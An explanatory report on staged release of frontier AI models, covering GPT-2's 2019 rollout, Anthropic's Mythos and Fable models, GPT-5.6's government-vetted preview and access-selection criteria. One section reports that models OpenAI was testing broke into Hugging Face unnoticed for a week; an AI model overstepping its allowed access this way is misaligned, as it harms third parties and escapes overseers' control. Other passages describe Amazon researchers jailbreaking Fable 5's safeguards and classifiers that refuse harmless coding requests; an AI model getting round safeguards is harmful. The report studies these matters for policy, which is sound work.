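# Staged deployment of frontier AI capabilities: who gets access, when, and on what evidence

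## What staged deployment is and what it is for

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. The model was general-purpose but strikingly good at computer security, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, under a programme that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes as a head start for defenders. In June the company invited roughly 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

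Staged deployment means releasing a capability in stages that differ in who may use it, when, and under which restrictions. Each stage has a defined group of users, a level of access and a condition for ending it, though developers often leave the condition vague. The widest stage, which some capabilities never reach, is general release, when anyone, or any paying customer, can use the model.

From stage to stage, a developer can vary who gets access, when they get it, how strong the capability is, and what safeguards apply. Project Glasswing is mainly a choice of who gets access. UA.News' *Google opens access to Gemini 4 Carbon and unveils agent swarm feature* reports a choice of timing: in autumn 2026 Google let a limited set of cybersecurity specialists use its Gemini 4 Carbon model for two weeks, then opened it to all paying developers and businesses. OpenAI varied the strength of the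 capability in 2019, when it released a small version of a language model months before the large one. Safeguards are measures that limit what a model will do or for whom. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, and running classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Vetted organisations get Mythos 5.2, and everyone else gets Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas.

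Mythos 5.2 belongs to an access tier, a level of permission tied to a class of users, with its own checks and restrictions. Tiers and stages can overlap. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a few customers in its Daybreak Red tier and planned to extend it to the whole tier over the following weeks, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Withholding a model from all customers is different, because no one outside the company gets access before others do. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released a successor nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

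### Three purposes

Developers have three different purposes in staging a release, and a stage that suits one of them may be badly built for another.

A developer may use staged deployment to learn what goes wrong while few people are exposed to it. To do this, it needs a first group that behaves somewhat like the later public, a way to observe that group, and a willingness to stop. OpenAI staged its 2019 release for this purpose. In August, it said it would watch how people used the second-largest version of its model before deciding whether to release the largest, and that malicious use could change the plan.

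A developer may instead stage a release to give defenders time. Defenders are people or organisations that use a capability to protect systems or people. The developer should then choose the early group by how much its members can protect, even if they don't resemble the public, and the stage should last about as long as the protective work takes. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while the public had no access to it.

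A developer may also stage a release because it is short of computing power. Suppose a company can serve a new model to only a tenth of its subscribers this month, and to all of them once another data centre opens. It can admit people by price, by lottery or in order of application. Their trustworthiness is irrelevant, and the stage ends when the hardware arrives. Outsiders will find it hard to tell how common this is, because the same restriction can both ration computing power and reduce the risk of harm. In Cheng, Lucas and colleagues' *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), Anthropic's researchers described Mythos Preview's skill at building complete attacks as "one of our primary motivations" for avoiding a general release. That wording allows for other motives but doesn't specify any.

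The purposes of staged deployment can also conflict. Fifty carefully vetted security teams are a sensible choice for repairing software, but they are very unlikely to attempt misuse. A developer that sees little misuse in a first stage with such a group has learned little about what a less careful group would do.

### Vulnerabilities, patches and disclosure

The best-documented staged releases of 2026 concern cybersecurity. Anthropic also restricts some biology capabilities, but the argument for giving defenders time comes largely from how people repair software, and it may not apply in fields where repair works differently.

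Finding flaws in software is a dual-use capability, meaning that it helps both defenders and attackers. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and an exploit is a working method for doing so. A patch changes the software to remove the vulnerability, but it protects only those who install it. Many users wait to install patches, with some reason. A hospital or a bank has to check first that the patch does not break anything else, and *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024.

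Delay in installing a patch is dangerous because the published patch also helps attackers. They compare the patched program with the old one, a technique called diffing, and the differences often show where the flaw is. They then attack machines that still run the old version. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". Security researchers use "zero-day" for a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, "N-day" for one that is public but not yet patched everywhere, and "patch gap" for the period in which N-days remain useful to attackers. AI has reduced the time defenders have to install a patch before attackers can exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos Preview can turn a newly disclosed vulnerability into a working exploit in hours, a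 job that used to take weeks. The measurement is Anthropic's own, but Landolt and colleagues report a similar fall, from days or weeks to hours, based on other research.

The standard way to handle a newly found software vulnerability is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to patch it. By convention the maker gets 90 days, sometimes with 30 more, which is meant to allow enough time for the work while discouraging stalling. Landolt and colleagues say this succeeds under three conditions: attackers don't already know the flaw, the maker patches it before someone else rediscovers it, and turning the patch back into an exploit takes long enough for users to update. AI makes the first two less likely to hold, because searching for flaws is now cheap enough that many people can find the same one independently. It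 also weakens the third by speeding up exploit-writing.

The number of vulnerabilities AI models can find also strains the disclosure process. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. Staged deployment extends the reasoning behind the 90-day disclosure convention from withholding a single flaw to restricting access to a model that can find thousands.

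### GPT-2, released in four sizes

OpenAI had tried staging seven years earlier, with a far weaker model and a different worry. GPT-2 was a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Its full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI described the full model but released only a much smaller one. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, such as misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but expected the decision to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss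 the issues.

In May it announced a plan of staged release, with larger versions going to selected research partners in the meantime.

| 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's grounds for releasing this size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) | Lets researchers experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) | Substantially less risky than the full model; many others could train something similar |
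| August | 774 million (first given as 762 million) | Follows research with partners on misuse and benefit |
| November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the previous size; no strong evidence of misuse |

Researchers learned several things about GPT-2 in the intervals between releases. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10, and the three larger sizes scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

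OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far, only some discussion of spam and phishing. It added that it could not be aware of every threat. This caveat is important because people ran GPT-2 on their own machines, where OpenAI could not see what they typed, so it was poorly placed to detect misuse.

Many language researchers objected from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academics reacted largely negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after press attention. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he had a copy and meant to publish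 it in open defiance. By November, language models larger than GPT-2 were already out, but OpenAI finished its schedule anyway, saying it wanted to give the field a complete test case. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the episode, presents the staging as time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI did use the time that way, but the record does not show whether the schedule prevented any harm.

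### Hosted access and open weights

OpenAI could not reverse any stage of GPT-2's release, because it published the weights (the file of parameters that makes up the trained model) and a developer cannot recall a file that others have downloaded. A model released this way has open weights. The alternative is hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and users send requests to it over the internet.

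*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) builds a general approach on this difference. A trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Structured access means arranging that use so that people can neither do harm with the model nor get around the restrictions. It requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what, either through the model's own behaviour or through procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from retraining or rebuilding the model without the restrictions, which would make the use controls largely ineffective.

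Shevlane argues against relying on selective publication because there is no "sweet spot" at which the technical information released permits only good uses. Microsoft researchers, for example, published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users either could not run it or found the missing code elsewhere and could do anything with it. Information also spreads, and whoever shares it cannot take it back. A developer that hosts a model can instead require people to log in, monitor them, exclude some, and withdraw a capability that causes problems. One objection is that hosting concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane answers that governments or other outside bodies could make the decisions about access.

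*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders six release options from closed to open: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open with training data and code. Towards the open end, outsiders can study and audit a system more easily, but the developer has less control over its use. Solaiman also found that language-model releases had grown more closed since GPT-2, especially among large companies. Staged release differs from the other five options because it is a way of moving between levels of access. A model can also become more open by accident. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

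### The adaptation buffer

A developer that hosts its model well still does not control how long a capability stays rare. Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A capability that needs a world-class computing cluster now may run on a good gaming computer in a couple of years. Restrictions on access to a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, must therefore become steadily more intrusive and will become less effective.

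Toner proposes treating the interval between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer, during which a society knows what is coming and can prepare. Preparation includes using the new models for defence, as well as measures that need no AI, such as training utility staff or planning for recovery after an attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to this kind of adaptation, as a complement to changing what models can do. Toner suggests that developers and governments can lengthen the buffer either by delaying wide availability for a while or by recognising the capability sooner, so that preparations start earlier.

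The buffer differs from the exclusive window, which is the time during which a first group has a capability that the public does not. The developer sets the window, but the buffer ends when a substitute offers a comparable capability, whether that is a rival's model, stolen weights, or a model that is free to download. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by about eight months. The lag may be shorter for particular tasks. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, though reproducing published examples is probably easier than finding the flaws in the first place.

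A buffer also has drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon say that it delays beneficial uses, makes a developer's claims about a model hard to check because few people can use it, and creates a divide between those who have the capability and those who do not. Toner concedes that a buffer may fail outright if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together, or if the necessary repairs prove too hard.

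### What has changed since 2019

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size and gave everyone access to each version. Developers now mostly host a single model and stage its release by varying who can use it and with which safeguards. Because they host the model, they can reverse a stage, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2. Anthropic had to do this in 2026, when Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, became unavailable under US export controls. The company later restored it to a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

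The feared harm is also more concrete. In 2019, OpenAI worried about uses it had not seen, whereas developers in 2026 can point to vulnerabilities their models have found and exploits their models have written. One company's experiment has also become common practice among its competitors. OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* noted the similarity to GPT-2.

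Governments have also become involved in the process. In June 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, at the Trump administration's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

The purpose of staged deployment has also shifted, from learning about a model towards giving defenders time, but the stages have not always lengthened to match. GPT-2's staged release took nine months in all. Google's two-week stage for Gemini 4 Carbon is less than a sixth of the time that the disclosure convention allows for fixing a single flaw. Specialists can report a good deal about a model in two weeks, but they can hardly use it to find, patch and test much software, let alone wait for users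 to install the patches.

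## Deciding whether a release needs stages, and who decides

Releasing a model in stages delays users' access and reduces the developer's sales, so a developer needs a reason to do it. To decide, it can ask whether the capability is dual-use, what it adds to what attackers already have, whether defenders can use the extra time, whether the safeguards are ready, whether the developer could undo the release, and how much the delay would harm legitimate users. The model Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026 is a useful test case for these questions because Anthropic released, withdrew and restored it in just over three weeks. The public got it as Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, while a small number of Project Glasswing partners got it as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards.

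### Six questions and one model

Staging suits dual-use capabilities, where a developer can hope to reach the helpful users before the harmful ones. A capability that helps only attackers should not be released to anyone, and one that cannot help them needs no stages, at least on safety grounds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. This skill is dual-use because a hospital's security team and a criminal gang would both begin by asking the model to find the flaws in a piece of code.

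The developer then has to compare the model with the tools attackers already have. If a free model can do the same thing, restricting the new one mostly inconveniences honest users, even if a demonstration looks alarming. The answer for the June model depended on the version. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 added a great deal to what attackers could already do. Fable 5 should have added almost nothing in computer security, because classifiers blocked dangerous requests and passed them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

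A head start helps only if defenders can use it. They need people to check the flaws that a model reports, maintainers to write patches and users to install them. President Trump tried to provide some of this on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse to check vulnerabilities and coordinate patching. He also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. Glasswing's partners could put the time to use because many of them maintain widely used software. In biology, the equivalent work, such as developing a drug, can take years, so a stage of a few weeks would achieve little.

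In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it suspected that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Before launching Fable 5, the company doubled the staff working on the problem. It also spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

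Anthropic also set the classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a user who got past the classifiers would usually reach only harmless material. The company kept customers' data for 30 days to trace any attack. A developer that works this way has to judge whether a jailbreak would take an attacker more effort than it is worth and whether staff would notice it in time, and an outsider can judge both differently.

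Anthropic hosts its models, so it could withdraw this one. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, examine what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. They point out that the developer can no longer recall the model, monitor its use or make anyone adopt a fix. They conclude that test results should trigger precautions sooner when a developer intends to publish the weights. It seems to follow that publishing weights should be the last stage, after the developer has seen how people use a hosted version. Even a hosted release is only partly reversible, since an attacker who has found a flaw still knows about it after losing access.

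Delay hurts everyone who would have used the capability well, including defenders outside the first group. Withholding weights also hurts defenders. Tse and colleagues note that defenders can run open models on their own machines to investigate flaws and respond to attacks, without depending on a few companies. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody counts the flaws that a security team would have fixed if it had had the model. Strict safeguards can hurt legitimate users too, and many of Fable 5's users complained that it refused too much.

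Together, the answers favour restricting Mythos 5 and releasing Fable 5 widely, as Anthropic did. The answer about safeguards is the least certain. If the safeguards failed badly, the public would effectively have Mythos 5, and on 12 June the US government acted as though that might happen.

### What the developers' frameworks settle

The leading developers have each published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to deploy without extra protection. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it could open an unprecedented new route to such harm. In computer security, a model reaches High if it automates the discovery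 and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice, and Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected, critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it deploys a High model, and requires them during development as well for a Critical one.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further measures. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case arguing that the measures reduce the risk enough. A governance body in the company must accept the case before the model becomes generally available. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever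 it lacked adequate safeguards, and now also considers whether it has a significant lead over competitors.

These frameworks cover in detail whether a company may deploy a model, but hardly address the order in which people should get it. They recognise restricted access as a protection. OpenAI lists limiting a model to trusted users among the possible safeguards, and the second version of Anthropic's policy required the company to set criteria for giving trusted users a model with fewer restrictions. But the frameworks do not specify which users get the model first, how long they have it before others do, or what result ends the stage. Google DeepMind comes closest by tying its review to general availability, but this leaves the earlier stages to the company's discretion.

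OpenAI's practice in 2026 supports this. It rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and still released it, starting with a few customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold, but OpenAI staged that release too. The threshold was presumably Critical, because OpenAI had treated its leading models as High in biology since 2025. OpenAI explained that Sol might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, which is a good reason to stage a release but is separate from the rating.

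The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more explicit. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. Its safety and security chapter lists "staging the access to the model" as an example mitigation. A developer might do this by limiting access to vetted users, by "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring", or by not publishing the weights at first. This outlines a sequence in which evidence from one stage informs the next. But because staging is only an example, a signatory can choose other mitigations, and one that does stage access can decide for itself who qualifies and how much monitoring is enough.

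### The executive order of 2 June

Before June 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the US Commerce Department, tested unreleased models by agreement with their developers. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated arrangements dating from 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. These agreements gave it no say in who received a model after testing.

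Trump's order gave the government a part in that choice, though developers' participation is nominally voluntary. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. The agencies also had to design a framework under which a developer could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days and then work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who would get early access. Trump ruled out treating any of this as authority for a mandatory licence.

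The order places the 30 days before release to the *other trusted partners*, so the public is at least two steps away, although press reports often describe the period as a review before public release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the delay to the open market can therefore run longer than 30 days. Trump set no time limit on the partner stage. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

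The order therefore set out a sequence that the developers' frameworks lack, in which the government gets access first, then chosen partners, then everyone else. But the agencies had until August to work out the details, and two large releases came out before they had done so.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, withdrawn and restored

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports, citing a person close to Anthropic, that government officials tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment before the company launched it. Three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

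Lutnick used export controls, which were separate from the new voluntary framework. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic now needed an individual licence to send either model abroad or make it available to a "foreign person" anywhere. US law treats giving a foreigner inside the country access to controlled technology as an export, so the rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so it switched both models off for everyone.

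An official said Commerce acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic says that researchers at Amazon, one of its main backers, got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

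Anthropic then tested what the model added by giving the same tasks to weaker models that were already available. Three of them, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only the safety margin, where the classifiers block routine defensive work as a precaution. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but the test is simple and others with access to those models could repeat it.

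Access came back in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he had considered the risk of diversion, meaning the model might end up with someone other than the approved user, and found the safeguards appropriate. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026) also noted. For four days the more dangerous version was legally available to some customers while the safer one was available to none. There is a logic to this apparently backwards order, since officials can check a short list of organisations but not the public.

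Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also refuses more of programmers' harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both extraordinarily strong. If they did, the original safeguards were hardly the emergency that the order implied.

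The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government tests. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first measure. A shared scale would have given both sides more than a verbal description of the problem to argue about, though it would not have bound Lutnick.

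### GPT-5.6 and its 20 customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day that Mythos 5 partly returned. It had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and at their request it began with a limited preview of Sol, the strongest version, for about 20 customers it did not name. The government approved each customer individually, as The Next Web (2026) also reported. OpenAI put this more mildly in public, saying that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

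Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI evaluated the model during this period and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. Quartz also observed that the arrangement went further than the executive order, because officials had in effect drawn up the access list. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, after 13 days.

OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a phased release, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the government caused. The company might have held a preview anyway, though probably with a different list. Neither side has published what the tests found or whether they changed the release, so there is no way to tell whether the 13 days made anyone safer.

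### Arguments over the June interventions

The government's security case began with the fear that foreign military intelligence services would get hold of Anthropic's models. That fear is serious for a model with Mythos 5's abilities, and a developer cannot assess it alone, because intelligence agencies know things about foreign services that companies do not. It also explains why the restriction was based on nationality. It fits much less well with the reported trigger, a jailbreak, which works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy, yet Lutnick's order left Americans free to use both models. Officials may have used the fastest legal power they had, since Trump had just disclaimed any power to require licences for releases. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland, Bloomberg) notes doubts about whether export controls can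 lawfully regulate access to a model at all.

Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former chief security officer at Facebook, rejected the factual basis for the action altogether. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found that any risks were also present in other public models, some of them Chinese. He said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action was justified, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

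The best argument in the government's defense is that a jailbreak is evidence about the safeguards as well as the information it extracted. If one technique gets through, another may follow and extract more. Anthropic answers that it built the safety margin for exactly this case, and that testers who attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours found no universal jailbreak. On the public evidence, Stamos and Anthropic have the stronger case. The government has published nothing to support a more serious interpretation, and Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

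Stamos added that the shutdown was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the administration wanted to beat China. Other critics also argued that it gave Chinese developers of open models more time, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). This part of the criticism is weaker, because nineteen days is short compared with the roughly eight months by which Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open models trail the best closed ones. Anthropic also did not have to stop developing its next model. The damage would be greater if customers came to expect that American models could suddenly become unavailable and chose suppliers accordingly.

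OpenAI objected to government approval of customers as a permanent practice, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad, and should not become "the long-term default". It took part because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. One reply is that a government can see needs that a developer's sales team would miss, and the executive order does mention rural hospitals and small utilities. But a list of about 20 unnamed customers is poor evidence that officials used their influence to meet such needs. A stronger reply is that somebody has to choose the first group, and a company has commercial reasons to favour its largest clients. That supports a government role with published criteria, but officials published none for GPT-5.6.

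Much of the remaining criticism was about procedure. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" with no law or oversight. On 18 June, members of Congress had asked who in the administration would decide on restoring access and whether other developers would receive similar orders (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Even if he is right about the law, a developer still cannot predict what would get its model removed or restored.

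Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute, through a process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. But it objected that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release anything. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, put some of the blame on the company. He said its chief executive had come to Washington in April and "spiked the cortisol level" with warnings about Mythos, though he acknowledged some truth in them. A developer that justifies a restricted release by warning of danger should probably expect officials to take the warning seriously.

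### The voluntary framework by December

An official said on 3 August that the administration had finished the voluntary framework, roughly on schedule, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use in testing, or when companies would start using the framework. The White House had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there has been no public sign of it since.

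Some secrecy is reasonable because attackers could learn from detailed test results, and Trump's order classified the benchmark itself. It is harder to see why the procedure should be secret, including how long a review lasts and how officials choose trusted partners. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely been left out when the White House previewed it. Those developers can't plan a release around the rules as the large companies that have read them can, even though mistakes in open releases are the hardest to undo.

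CAISI, which would presumably do part of the testing, has grown weaker in the meantime. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and attention, but critics fear the White House could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry.

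The administration's visible effort has moved to a separate voluntary accord on self-policing, which it reached with six technology companies in September. Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum standards for internal controls, and a committee of its board should aim to have met to review compliance. None of these milestones covers who gets a new model first or for how long.

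## Choosing which groups get access first

Companies and governments choose from much the same groups when deciding who gets access first. Giving any of these groups early access has a benefit and a risk.

| Group | What an early place buys | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | They can find problems before any outsider has access | They may share the same blind spots, and a model under test can do damage itself |
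| Government evaluators | Independent tests, informed by secret intelligence | Officials may delay the release or want the capability for their own attacks |
| Makers of widely used software | One fix protects everyone who installs it | Spies already target them, and they are often the best defended anyway |
| Operators of essential services | Protection for services whose failure hurts people quickly | Many lack the staff to use the model or guard their access to it |
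| Security firms | Skilled users who each protect many clients | They gain an advantage over rivals, and their skills also suit attack |
| Vetted individuals | People who will examine neglected software | Large numbers are hard to check and supervise |
| Paying customers | Varied everyday use, and revenue | Payment is weak evidence of good intentions |
| Free users | Evidence of how the wider public behaves | They are numerous and hard to trace |
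| Users abroad | Protection for systems that many countries share | They are harder to vet, and export rules may forbid it |

The risk from staff access is easy to miss. In July 2026, models OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not find out for a week, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. Internal testing therefore needs its own restrictions, even though no customer is involved.

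Government evaluators can give outsiders some evidence about a model that few people can use. The UK's AI Security Institute had direct access to Mythos Preview and published an assessment of its capabilities, which *Mythos And AI Hacking* (Vickers, 2026) called the only independent one in the world. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the same institute and to CAISI, according to Developments Today's *A cyber defense program built around controlled access*.

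Security firms can pass the benefit on to organisations that would never qualify for access themselves. OpenAI lets Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its models into security products and managed services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI has also gone much further than Anthropic in admitting individuals. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) contrasts a small closed circle with OpenAI's programme, which uses identity checks to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. The closed circle reduces misuse, but it can limit the benefit to a few defenders and make it depend on one company's private decisions.

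### Six criteria and how they conflict

A developer can rank candidates for early access by six criteria. The first is reach, or how many other people or organisations the recipient protects by doing its own job well. The second is consequence, or how much harm would follow if an attacker broke into the recipient. The third is whether the recipient has people who can check the model's findings and act on them. The fourth is whether it is trustworthy, and secure enough that nobody steals its access. The fifth is whether the developer can learn from how the recipient uses the model. The sixth is fairness, or whether those left out have a reasonable complaint about the choice.

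Organisations whose failure would do the most harm are often poorly equipped to use a new tool. Vickers reports that outdated technology makes up 10% to 50% of the systems in Britain's National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals. A researcher at the Alan Turing Institute told him that the trusts also have fairly small IT teams. Giving such a team a model that finds 500 flaws may only add to its backlog.

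Reach also conflicts with security, though less obviously. A company whose software runs on a billion devices usually guards its accounts well, but foreign intelligence services already have strong reasons to attack it, and early access gives them another. Trustworthy users tend to be less useful as testers, although they can still show whether the safeguards obstruct honest work.

Fairness is hard to combine with most of the other criteria, because reach, ability and security all favour large, rich organisations. Commercial interest adds to the suspicion that the selection is unfair. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

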